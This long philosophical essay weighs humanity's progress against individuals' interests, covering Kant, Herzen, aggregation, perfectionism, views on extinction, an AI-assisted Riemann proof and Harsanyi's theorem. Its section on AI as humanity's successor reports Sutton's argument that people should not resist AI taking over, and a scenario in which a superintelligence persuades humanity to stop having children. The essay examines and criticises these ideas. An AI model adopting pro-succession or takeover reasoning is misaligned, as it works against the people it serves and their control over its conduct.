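# Humanity's progress and the interests of individuals: how they are weighed, and who gets a say over advanced AI

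## The question and its basic terms

Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about whether the progress of humanity as a whole can justify the burdens it places on the people who live through it. Kant gave a classic statement of this problem in his 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, which describes history as the slow development of human abilities. The same problem now arises with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose makers promise benefits to humanity while some of the burdens fall on particular people.

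Kant argued that reason grows by trial, practice and instruction, and that nobody lives long enough to learn its full use, so each generation has to hand on what it has learned. Human abilities therefore develop fully in the species and not in any individual. This means that earlier generations toil on a building that only the latest will have the luck to live in. Kant found this "strange" and "puzzling", but thought it unavoidable for a species whose members die while the species goes on.

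The toil includes a good deal of suffering. In Kant's account, people need one another's company but can hardly stand it. The resulting rivalry drives them first to work and then to war, until the ruin of war pushes states into a league that keeps the peace. Kant wrote as though nature aimed for people to make themselves worthy of living well, whether or not they lived well.

Johann Gottfried Herder, once Kant's pupil, objected that on this account earlier generations serve merely as means. The Russian socialist Alexander Herzen made the same complaint in *From the Other Shore* (1850), a book about the failed revolutions of 1848. In a dialogue that *Alexander Herzen’s radical liberalism* (2022) quotes at length, one speaker asks who people are working for if progress is the goal. He compares the living to caryatids, carved figures that serve as columns, holding up a floor for others to dance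 on some day. He says that an infinitely distant goal is "a trap" and that a real goal must be nearer, at the least the labourer's wage or some pleasure in the work. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin credits Herzen with the phrase "chronological unfairness", for the way later generations benefit from their predecessors' labour without making the same sacrifices.

McCloughan (2003), in *Kant's Theory of Progress*, separates two accounts of how progress is unfair to earlier generations, which readers tend to confuse. In the first, the early generations do all the building, without meaning to and without benefit, and the later ones simply move in. In the second, every generation works and gains something, though later ones gain more. The second is much less unfair, since the burdens are shared equally and only the benefits are unequal. Some modern Kantians read Kant this way. McCloughan thinks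 they miss what troubled Kant, because the building stands for lasting peace between states and the labour is largely war. People who live after that peace is reached have a different kind of life from those who fought for it, not just somewhat more of the same goods.

The philosopher John Rawls answered this complaint by saying that the feeling of unfairness is natural but misplaced, since nobody can now do anything for the dead. Patheos' *Chronological injustice* (2013) starts from the same fact but suggests that only resurrection could put the matter right. McCloughan accepts Rawls's answer only so long as each generation goes on working for the next. If that work were ever finished, the people enjoying the result might have good reason to feel uneasy about how they came by it. Rawls's answer also applies only to past losses, so it doesn't help someone whose loss still depends on a decision.

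Herzen's own position is harder to determine than the caryatids suggest. Togawa, in *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について* (a study of *From the Other Shore*), warns against taking the realist speaker in these dialogues for Herzen himself. *The Invisible Future* (2025) points out that the same speaker later welcomes a revolution in which the innocent and the guilty will perish together. The speaker reasons that each generation is complete in itself, so nobody need regret that an old society gains nothing from the one that replaces it. Berlin drew the opposite lesson in an essay on Herzen in The New York Review of Books, stressing that the promised happiness may never arrive, while the suffering inflicted for its sake is certain. *The Invisible Future* makes a fair case that Berlin read selectively. The disagreement shows that "each generation is an end in itself" does not settle what anyone may do to the generation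 now alive.

### Three questions

Kant and Herzen were dealing with several problems at once, and so are most people who talk about human progress. It helps to separate three of them.

Whether humanity can progress while many of its members do not benefit depends mostly on what counts as progress. Kant measured it by the abilities of the species and by the laws under which people and states live, and on that measure the answer is clearly yes. The answer is also yes, though less comfortable, if progress means a rise in total or average welfare, because either can rise while many people gain nothing or lose. The answer is no only if progress means that every person's life gets better, and very little in history would meet that standard.

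If humanity can progress in this way, may that progress override the interests of those who lose by it? This is a moral question that no fact about growth or invention can answer. Someone can accept that mechanised weaving made later generations far richer and still doubt that this justified leaving the handloom weavers to poverty. Overriding an interest also differs from ignoring it. A government that closes a dangerous mine may give full weight to the miners' wages and still decide that the lives saved matter more. Philosophers disagree about how to weigh such interests, and about whether some losses should never be imposed, however large the benefit.

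The remaining question is who is entitled to decide. A surgeon may be right that an operation would help a patient, but has no right to perform it if the patient refuses. Similarly, a company might correctly judge that a technology would benefit the world but lack the authority to impose its risks. An elected parliament may have every right to decide and still decide badly. So an argument that a project would do more good than harm doesn't establish whose decision it was, and people who lose a fair vote may still have a sound objection.

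### Terms

Welfare means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Aggregate welfare is the sum of the welfare of everyone affected. A claim is a person's reason to demand an option or object to it, and the more that person stands to gain or lose, the stronger the claim. Someone with nothing at stake has no claim, however strongly they feel about the matter.

Aggregation combines the gains or losses of different people, so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. People routinely do this without comment. A city that builds a tram line, for example, weighs small time savings for thousands of passengers against several months of noise for the people who live along the route. Aggregation becomes controversial when one person's loss is severe and each gain is slight.

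A separate dispute concerns whose welfare should count. Philosophers call a family of positions "person-affecting views", and the version that matters most here is a narrow one that counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist, depending on what we do. The narrow view therefore excludes Kant's later generations, while on an impersonal view they may make up nearly everyone who matters, because there could be so many of them.

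### A policy for a hundred people

In a hypothetical population of 100, a policy would give 99 people 2 units of welfare each and take 50 units from the remaining person. The units are fictional, since there is no agreed scale for comparing people's welfare, but they make the disagreement easy to see.

The gains come to 99 × 2 = 198. Subtracting the loss of 50 leaves a rise in aggregate welfare of 148, or 1.48 per person on average. Anyone who decides by adding up gains and losses will favour the policy. With gains of this size, 25 gainers would exactly balance the loss, and any more would raise the total.

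Another method compares individual claims one at a time instead of adding them up. Each of the 99 gainers has 2 units at stake and the loser has 50, so the loser has the stronger claim in every comparison, and the policy fails on this method. Even a million gainers would not change the result, because each would still have only 2 units at stake.

Both methods use the same figures, and both do the arithmetic correctly. They differ in whether they allow 99 small claims to combine to outweigh a large one. A compromise called limited aggregation lets smaller claims combine against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. Here it would probably favor the loser, given the gap between 2 and 50, but its defenders have to specify how close the claims must be.

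If people can transfer welfare to one another, the gainers can fully compensate the loser. Each gainer gives up 50 ÷ 99, or about 0.51 units, and keeps about 1.49. The total gain is still 148, but nobody is worse off than before. If each gainer gives up 0.52 units instead, all 100 people gain 1.48.

Compensating the loser sometimes solves the problem, but only if the transfer actually takes place and can make up for the loss. Some economic tests require only that the gainers *could* compensate the loser. Money can replace lost wages fairly well, but it is a much poorer substitute for a trade that someone spent thirty years learning, and it cannot compensate someone who has died.

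Suppose next that only 20 of the 99 gainers are alive. The other 79 will exist only if the policy goes ahead, and each would then have a life worth 2 units. An impersonal total that gives their lives full weight is still 148. The narrow person-affecting total is 20 × 2 − 50 = −10, which counts against the policy. The 20 living gainers also couldn't compensate for the loss of 50 units, because they gain only 40 between them. Herzen's speaker describes a similar predicament, in which most of the beneficiaries arrive too late to compensate those who bore the losses.

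The example leaves out how well off the people were to begin with, which is important to prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It also assumes that everyone knows in advance who will lose. If they don't, one has to choose whether to judge the policy by each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by how people fare once the outcome is known (*ex post*).

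The figures also cannot show who should make the choice. If everyone votes for their own interest, the policy passes a majority vote by 99 to 1. A rule requiring unanimous consent would block it, unless the 99 first agreed to compensate the loser. An outside planner could use either method of weighing and impose the result on all 100. Each of these procedures needs its own justification, beyond the fact that the sum is 148.

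### Advanced AI and four positions

Advanced AI makes the three questions harder to put off. The companies building it promise everyone benefits such as better medicine, cheaper goods and faster science. But the job losses and risks fall on people who did not choose the technology. Trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, increases those risks. If such a system went badly wrong, it could harm people who had never used it or heard of the company that made it.

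AI also differs from the history that worried Kant, because identifiable companies and governments make the decisions and can foresee at least roughly who may lose. McCloughan observes that people can complain of being used merely as a means only if somebody uses them. In Kant's account nature fills that role, and without it there is nobody obvious to accuse, since later generations cannot have exploited people who died before them. Many of those who gain or lose from AI will also be alive at the same time, so Rawls's point about the dead does not excuse anyone from asking the losers for their agreement or compensating them.

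Four positions differ on when progress may go ahead at some people's expense. The first is that progress has value of its own, so the growth of knowledge or human powers counts in favour of an action even if nobody's life goes better as a result. The second is to add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the option with the greatest total. The third, contractualism, is that an act is right if those who do it can justify it to each person it affects, because each person has only their own life and someone else's gain does not make up for their loss. The fourth allows progress only within side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person however much good would result, and only if the people who lose by it are compensated.

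## Whether humanity's progress has value apart from people's welfare

Most people who praise progress value it for what it does for people. Vaccines are good because fewer children die, and washing machines because they save hours of drudgery. The first of the four positions is that progress also has value of its own. If astronomers discovered how common life is in the universe, someone who holds this position would call the discovery good even if it cured nobody, made nobody richer and cheered nobody up. Opponents would doubt that it could be good without being good for anyone.

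### Excellence and unfinished projects

Perfectionism is the view that the good consists in developing human capacities to a high degree. The philosopher Thomas Hurka defended it in *Perfectionism* (1993). For him, these capacities are physical powers, theoretical reason (roughly, knowing and understanding) and practical reason (forming and carrying out ambitious plans). He does not treat their development as a kind of welfare. A mathematician who ruins her health proving a hard theorem may achieve something excellent and still be worse off.

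Perfectionists have to decide whose excellence counts. Nietzsche wrote that humanity should work to produce great individuals, which would turn most people into Herzen's caryatids, holding up a floor for others to dance on. Hurka counts everyone's development, and argues that this usually favours a fairly equal distribution of resources. Even Nietzsche's version needs particular people to be excellent. If no individual knows or achieves more than before, a perfectionist has nothing new to count. Perfectionism can therefore value progress apart from welfare, but only when the progress is in what individuals know or achieve.

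*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) makes an argument about achievements that belong to no single person, starting from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's remark that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because some of its long-term endeavours are incomplete. Knutzen's main example is science, which has a goal, the systematic comprehension of nature, that people can approach over many generations. Art probably has no such goal, so it may be worth continuing but cannot be completed. Knutzen compares science to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which only the last runner crosses the line but the whole team wins. This partly answers Herder's complaint that earlier generations serve merely as means, since the early runners share in the achievement, but it is a weaker answer for people who never agreed to take part.

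To show that this value differs from welfare, Knutzen argues that scientific progress would obviously still matter even if it left future people no better off. Knutzen also compares futures with the same average welfare. For example, one future might last 10,000 years with little cultural development, and another might last 5,000 years in which humanity reaches its full potential. If both have the same population at any given time, the first contains twice as much welfare, yet Knutzen thinks it could be rational to choose the second.

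These examples are less decisive than they look. Some philosophers think understanding and achievement make a life go better even when they bring no pleasure. On their view, it is hard to add a great deal of knowledge while holding welfare fixed, because something else in those lives would have to get worse to offset the gain. Someone who finds the second future attractive may therefore be picturing better lives.

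Knutzen also raises an awkward comparison, in which people hold up lights in a chain across the Earth, forming a pattern that would look beautiful from space. Nobody will ever see it, and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. The exercise is pointless, and Knutzen asks why cultural progress is any different if it doesn't improve anyone's life. Knutzen replies that science aims at something worth having, and that people can take part in it, identify with it and find meaning in it. The reply is reasonable, but it depends largely on people's involvement in science, and a science that nobody understood or cared about would look a lot like the chain of lights.

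Knutzen leaves open how much weight this value has, and allows that welfare might almost always outweigh it. So even if the argument succeeds in giving us a reason to hope that science continues, it falls far short of justifying taking away someone's livelihood for that purpose.

### Humanity as something to preserve

The philosopher Johann Frick made a different case in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). Frick denies that anyone has a reason to create people just because those people would be happy, so he cannot object to extinction by pointing to all the happy lives it would prevent. He argues instead that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Many people already think this way about animal species, languages and great works of art. Humans can reason, make music and act on moral grounds, so humanity seems to have at least as good a claim to final value. The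 proper response to this sort of value is to preserve the thing that has it. Someone can therefore want humanity to survive without wanting there to be as many people as possible, just as they can with tigers.

Frick's account helps with a puzzle from Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference from extinction is that other people will outlive them, and it isn't obvious why that should matter so much. Frick can say that it matters because something valuable carries on, without counting the happiness of vast future populations.

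The essay *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick leaves open what the survival of humanity means, and suggests that people tend to picture humanity as a corporate entity, independent of its members. They have some reason to, because if humanity were just the set of people now alive, it would disappear within about 120 years whatever anyone did.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but the last people die without successors. Scheffler conjectures that people in these situations would stop valuing many of the things they now do. Blumenthal-Barby, in *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, lists research in science,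 technology and medicine among the activities that would suffer.

If Scheffler is right, the future existence of strangers matters more to people, in some ways, than their own survival. People know that they and everyone they love will die, and mostly carry on as before. Cholbi (2015) adds that, since people will experience nothing after they die, their concern for what happens then shows that they value things besides their own experiences.

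Nobody has tested how people would react if they learned that humanity would soon end. The philosopher Susan Wolf replied to Scheffler that they could still find value in their present lives, and might look after one another in the time left. People who know the species must end eventually also don't seem much troubled by it, which counts somewhat against Scheffler, though a date millions of years away may just feel unreal.

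If the conjecture is true, though, it shows that humanity's survival is important *to people*, who would lose much of what makes their lives worthwhile if they knew the end was near. That reason for prolonging the species is based on individuals. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons are of this kind, because they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks the impartial reasons may eventually favour ending the species. So Scheffler's thought experiments are weaker support than they first seem for the idea that humanity matters apart from its members.

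### Good for humanity, good for someone

The opposing view is that whatever is good for humanity must be good for someone. Philosophers call this normative individualism, and it goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that "the community is a fictitious body" whose interest is the sum of its members' interests. Normative individualism doesn't settle how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Bentham thought it right to add up everyone's interests. Robert Nozick also denied that there is a social entity with a good of its own, but he took this as a reason not to add them up.

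The case for individualism is clearest from the position of someone who loses. If a dam floods a farmer's land, officials can tell her that it gives clean water to a city. She may think this a bad trade, but they have at least pointed to people who gained. If they tell her that nobody gained but humanity advanced, it is hard to see what sort of justification that is. Nobody can check with humanity whether it benefited, either, so we have to rely on whoever claims to speak for it.

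Knutzen accepts part of this. Someone can value progress for its own sake and still agree with Bentham that there is no collective person, just as a runner can want her team to win without believing that the team is a separate entity with its own moral status. The remaining dispute is about whether an outcome can be better without being better for anybody.

Larry Temkin, a philosopher who has written at length against the individualist principle, thinks an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. Many people would find something bad about a change that made cruel people much happier than kind ones, even if it left nobody worse off. This example suggests that individualism has exceptions. But it concerns justice, and someone who thinks progress is another exception would need a separate argument.

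### Whether extinction is bad beyond the deaths

The two sides disagree more sharply about extinction than about ordinary progress. In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres asked whether it would be so bad if superintelligence caused human extinction, and if so why. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if it involved suffering or early death. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what would then never exist, such as happy lives, art or a finished science. Torres also discusses pro-extinctionists, who think an end to humanity would be an improvement, though most reject any violent means to it.

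In one of Torres's scenarios, a superintelligence persuades everyone that it is wrong to have children, and humanity dies out over 120 years without anyone being killed. If the arguments were good and nobody acted under pressure, an equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in this. Torres mostly accepts that conclusion, with some sympathy for further-loss views. Frick and Knutzen would say that something of great value had been lost.

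For the scenario to test the disagreement properly, the last generation must also be content. Torres points out that people who knew everything was ending might suffer a kind of despair that ordinary disasters don't cause, and an individualist can count that despair like any other harm. Someone who still sees a loss when the last generation is content has a reason to doubt individualism, but perhaps not a strong one. People who imagine the scenario are alive now and attached to human things, so they would probably feel a loss whether or not there was one.

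Bioethics Today asks whether the importance of future generations could ever justify mandates or coercion. In the voluntary scenario, the only way to keep humanity going would be to make people have children they don't want. Humanity's survival would need enormous value to justify this, and neither Frick's argument nor Knutzen's shows that it has such value.

Murilo Vilaça's 2026 reply to Torres is mostly about method. He objects, fairly, that Torres declares the existing philosophical work inadequate without properly reviewing it, and he finds it unsurprising that killing everyone would be bad. He also thinks that superintelligence may be a "charismatic" threat that captures the imagination and draws attention away from dangers supported by better evidence. This objection matters when deciding how much effort to spend on preventing such a catastrophe, but a scenario doesn't have to be likely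 to show what someone values. Torres is also sceptical of the superintelligence story and uses it only to compare views.

### AI as humanity's successor

Vilaça also complained that Torres had linked him to "digital eugenics", the project of replacing biological people with digital ones. He and Andrea Lavazza had concluded that if human extinction were imminent and irreversible, creating silicon-based successors that preserved some of what is valuable about humans would be better than doing nothing. As Vilaça says, this is not an argument for replacing anyone.

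Other people do welcome a succession. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to take over from humanity and not resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession by AI, or by AI-enhanced humans, is inevitable. He suggested that people could regard the new beings as their offspring and be proud of them.

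The roboticist Hans Moravec had called such machines "mind children" in 1988. The writer Daniel Faggella says the aim should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life.

The idea fits well with some ways of valuing progress. Knutzen writes about human beings carrying the baton forward, but if what matters is that somebody comprehends nature, it isn't obvious why that somebody must always be human. Some definitions of humanity can make the step from human to non-human successors easy to miss. Torres notes that Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants of at least comparable moral status. On such definitions, an AI might kill all eight billion living people without causing human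 extinction, but their deaths would be no less bad for them.

Sutton's four steps are disputable as a forecast, since governments could in principle agree to limits. Even if the steps are correct, it follows only that succession will happen. Old age is also inevitable, but that is no reason to hasten it. To show that succession would be good, Sutton would also have to argue that the successors' lives or achievements would be valuable.

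Nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious. Bostrom described a future full of economic and technological marvels in which nothing is conscious as "a Disneyland with no children". If AI systems have no experiences, an individualist would say that such a world contains no one for whom anything is good. A perfectionist who values achievement for its own sake might find value in it, but would have to explain why it is better than the chain of lights.

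If the successors were conscious and flourishing, the individualist would count their lives, but could still object on behalf of the people they displaced, who might not have agreed to be replaced. Frick's and Scheffler's arguments also count against replacement, because both concern keeping something that people already value. Scheffler thinks that robots that cared for the last humans would not make up for the absence of new people. Caregivers are not quite successors, but the example suggests that people want more from the future than someone to keep things running.

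### Mathematics that few people understand

Mathematics now provides a real case, since AI produces major results faster than people can absorb them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

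Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but hardly any of them can yet say why. Alpöge published no paper with the Lean proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a written version at 60,000 pages. Within two days, Michael Rubinstein (2026) had posted a 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems. The draft reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove them, although the Lean proof itself is complete.

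Some philosophers think this misses the point of proving things. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. A mathematician who follows one can believe the result for her own reasons, without taking anybody's word for it. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) quotes his colleague Bill Thurston making a similar point: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

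The Oxford mathematician András Juhász made the opposite case in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), a month before the Riemann proof. He thinks mathematics exists to advance public knowledge, not to give researchers a rewarding journey. He argues that cancer researchers who could find a cure with AI in weeks would have no business refusing because they valued running experiments. This is a strong argument against banning AI from mathematics. But although a patient can benefit from a drug that nobody understands, it is less clear what the public gets from such a theorem. Juhász answers that other people can study and generalise the techniques in a proof, but he is explicitly discussing proofs that humans can read.

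The public gets something even before that. Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers in 1976, but his proof that it always works assumed the generalised form of the hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude proved that form too, so the test is now known to always work. Anyone can rely on it without understanding the proof.

The organisers of STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, face the same problem on a smaller scale. The 2027 programme committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. Such authors could not answer basic questions about their results, which would defeat much of the purpose of a meeting. The committee also expected many more submissions. The previous two conferences received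 about 800 each, and the public list on the STOC site has 1,665 for 2027. The increase doesn't show how many authors fail to understand their work, and the committee gives no estimate.

The committee still allows everyone to use AI, but requires each paper to come with a video in which an author explains it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should last 20 to 30 minutes and reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. That is striking in a field that has always valued correct theorems, although the committee says it still mainly evaluates the paper. The committee treats a result that nobody can explain as worth less to the field than the same result with someone who can explain it.

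Whether humanity's knowledge has grown therefore depends on whether one counts the truths people know or what they understand. People know more truths than they did, and can build on them. Communities already knew things that no single member fully grasped. The classification of finite simple groups, a landmark of twentieth-century algebra, fills thousands of pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and few people have ever mastered all of it. But somebody understood each part when it was written, which is how Kant imagined knowledge accumulating in the species. Much of the Riemann proof has not yet been understood by anyone.

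This is a problem for people who value knowledge for its own sake, perhaps more than for individualists. An individualist can value the proof for its uses and for the pleasure and insight it gives people who come to understand it. Hurka most values knowledge that explains many other things a person knows, so merely learning that the hypothesis is true adds little. Knutzen's goal for science is comprehension, which requires someone to understand the proof. On either account, most of the proof's value will come only as mathematicians work through it.

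Someone who sees AI as humanity's successor could reply that Claude already understands the proof and humans just haven't caught up. A correct proof this difficult is good evidence that Claude can work with the ideas, but much weaker evidence that Claude has a point of view from which understanding them is worth anything.

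## The case for adding up everyone's gains and losses

Someone who thinks progress is good only because of what it does for people must still weigh some people's gains against others' losses. Utilitarians do this by adding up the gains and losses, and hold that it doesn't matter whose they are. If a drug spares one patient a week of pain, sparing a second patient the same pain does just as much good. Someone who refuses to add seems to think that the second patient's relief counts for less because the first patient has already been helped.

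Utilitarians see adding up everyone's gains and losses as a form of equal concern. A landlord's toothache deserves the same weight as a tenant's. When a policy raises the total but leaves one person worse off, its defenders can tell her that they counted her loss in full and that other people's combined gains were larger.

But giving everyone's welfare equal weight doesn't by itself mean we should add it up. Suppose we can give two people 5 units of welfare each, or give one of them 12 and the other nothing. The total is higher under the unequal option, at 12 rather than 10. If we instead follow the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, we should choose the equal option. This rule is also impartial, because swapping the two people wouldn't change the result. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill, Sidgwick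 and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took adding up welfare for granted.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi supplied the missing argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by considering choices with uncertain results. He used expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. It gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' utilities.

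Utility numbers come from how a person ranks gambles. Suppose the best outcome for a patient called Ann is a full cure, with a utility of 1, and the worst is no treatment, with a utility of 0. If partial relief is exactly as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of the cure and a 40 per cent chance of no treatment, its utility is 0.6.

Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences obey this theory, and that society's preferences obey it too. He then connected them with a principle that economists call ex ante Pareto. If everyone prefers one prospect to another, society must prefer it as well, and if everyone is indifferent, so is society. From these premises he derived a weighted sum:

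W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Here W is society's utility, each U is one person's utility, and each a is the weight on that person.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this for two people with hardly any mathematics. Suppose Ann could have her partial relief, worth 0.6 to her, and Bob, who has a different illness, could have a treatment worth 0.5 to him. On society's scale, treating neither is worth 0 and curing both is worth 1. We want to find x, the value on that scale of giving both of them their partial treatments.

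Two lotteries are each decided by a fair coin toss. In the joint lottery, Ann and Bob both get their treatments on heads, and neither gets anything on tails. In the split lottery, only Ann gets treatment on heads and only Bob on tails. Each of them has a 50% chance of treatment in either lottery, so both are indifferent between the two, and by the Pareto principle society must be indifferent too. The joint lottery is worth half of x, the value of treating both. The split lottery is worth half the value of treating Ann alone plus half the value of treating Bob alone. So x must equal the value of treating Ann alone plus the value of treating Bob alone.

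These values depend on Ann's and Bob's own utilities. If Bob gets nothing whatever happens, only Ann's interests are at stake, and her partial relief is as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of a cure. Treating her alone is therefore worth 0.6 times the value that society puts on curing her alone. By the same reasoning, treating Bob alone is worth 0.5 times the value of curing him alone. If society values curing either of them alone at 0.5, then x = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55.

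An egalitarian may object that the split lottery is worse than the joint lottery, because it always leaves either Ann or Bob with nothing, while the joint lottery always treats them alike. Anyone who holds this view has to reject the Pareto principle for risky choices. Harsanyi thought that egalitarians should dispute this premise rather than the ones about rationality.

A planner who refuses to simply add up utilities, though, can end up choosing something that everyone considers worse. Suppose the planner can give two people 4 units of utility each, or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 10 and which gets 0. Both would prefer the gamble, which gives each an expected 5 units. A planner who chooses the certain 4 for the sake of equality gives both a prospect they consider worse. The forum essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an AI acting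 for everybody could likewise make a choice that is bad for every person if it did anything other than add up utilities. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more.)

Critics also can't get far from a weighted sum by relaxing the Pareto principle only slightly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the Pareto conditions nearly hold, society's utility function stays close to a weighted sum. The gap is at most half the number that measures how far the conditions may fail.

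### Weights and the meaning of utility

The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. A society could satisfy every premise while giving a duke's utility ninety times the weight of a labourer's. Mongin (2010) gets equal weights by adding a condition of anonymity, roughly that it doesn't matter which person has which utility. The premises about risk therefore lead to adding up utilities, but weighting them equally also requires equal concern for each person.

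Harsanyi also argued for equal weights more directly, in a passage from the 1955 paper that *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes. Someone judging impartially should imagine having an equal chance of being in anyone's place. A rational person in that position would choose the option with the highest average utility. Average and total utility always rank options the same way when the number of people is fixed, but they can rank them differently when a choice affects how many people will ever live.

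Even equal weights mean little until someone has settled how Ann's units compare with Bob's, because doubling the numbers on Ann's scale and halving her weight leaves society's choices the same. This was part of Amartya Sen's complaint. Mongin (1994) reports that Sen wanted a foundation for utilitarianism in which one could specify people's utilities independently, and the weights would not change with them.

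Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, also doubted that Harsanyi's utilities measure welfare at all. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recall that economists acclaimed Harsanyi's results as pathbreaking before Sen criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics. A person's utilities represent how they rank gambles. We could represent the same rankings with other numbers, such as the squares of the utilities, if we gave up the convenience of valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes. Society's ranking would stay the same, but we would now calculate it by adding the square roots of the new numbers. The premises don't determine which set of numbers measures how well people's lives go.

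Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the problem by supposing that utility is the square root of welfare. Two people with 5 units of welfare each have a total utility of about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has 0, the total is about 3.16. Under Harsanyi's premises, the equal outcome would be better, even though both outcomes contain 10 units of welfare and a utilitarian should therefore be indifferent between them.

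To close this gap, a utilitarian can add Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives them at least as much expected welfare. It implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is just as good for you as keeping what you have. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this is hard to believe, but suggest that the hypothesis may have indirect support. Given impartiality, Harsanyi's premises require the same attitude to risk for everyone, and risk neutrality looks like the least arbitrary choice. But it is surprising that everyone must share one attitude to risk, so this could equally be a reason to doubt one of the premises.

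The philosopher John Broome suggests instead that welfare may have no definite amounts until we choose a way to measure it. If one box is "twice the size" of another, this might mean twice the volume or twice the length of each side. We could similarly choose to measure welfare by people's attitudes to gambles. The sum would then be correct, but partly because we had defined the units to make it so.

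The theorem still connects risk in one life to inequality between lives. If it is reasonable to be cautious about risks to one person's welfare, Harsanyi's premises require a matching preference for giving benefits to people who are worse off.

### A coin toss or an outright gift

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond rejected a different premise, that society's preferences should obey expected utility theory. Suppose a government has one indivisible good to give to A or B, who need it equally. Whoever receives it gets 1 unit of utility and the other gets 0. Giving it to A produces (1, 0), which sums to 1. Tossing a coin produces either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the sum is still 1. Before the toss, each person has an expected utility of 0.5, and these also add up to 1.

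Suppose society can give a good to either A or B, and the two outcomes are equally good. Under expected utility theory, tossing a coin to decide can't be better than simply giving the good to A. Yet most people would think the toss fairer, because it gives B a chance. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) cites the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped to force some passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that those in the boat should have drawn lots.

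Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people's talents and circumstances already depend on accidents of birth and life history, which he called "the great biological lottery produced by nature", and he saw no reason why an official's lottery should be any fairer. A related worry is that if fairness requires a coin toss, it seems to require another as soon as A has won, and then another, so that nobody ever gets the good.

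Epstein and Segal answer that a lottery changes people's claims. Once A has won a fair toss, B no longer has an equal claim, so there is no reason to toss again. They say the same about Harsanyi's example of a government that reshuffles everyone's genes at random. People already got their genes by chance, so reshuffling them would not make things fairer. Sen noted that the utilitarian's view is the odd one here, because a utilitarian would be indifferent about the reshuffle.

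Epstein and Segal's answer is convincing about repeated tosses, but it leaves open when the accounting should begin. If B was unlucky at birth, someone could say that B has already lost a fair lottery. Their theory doesn't settle whether A and B have equal claims to start with.

They do show that a concern for fair chances can be consistent. One of the formulas they allow for two people is W = ½(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂, where each U is a person's *expected* utility. Giving the good to A scores ½, while the toss gives each person an expected utility of 0.5 and scores ¼ + ½ = ¾.

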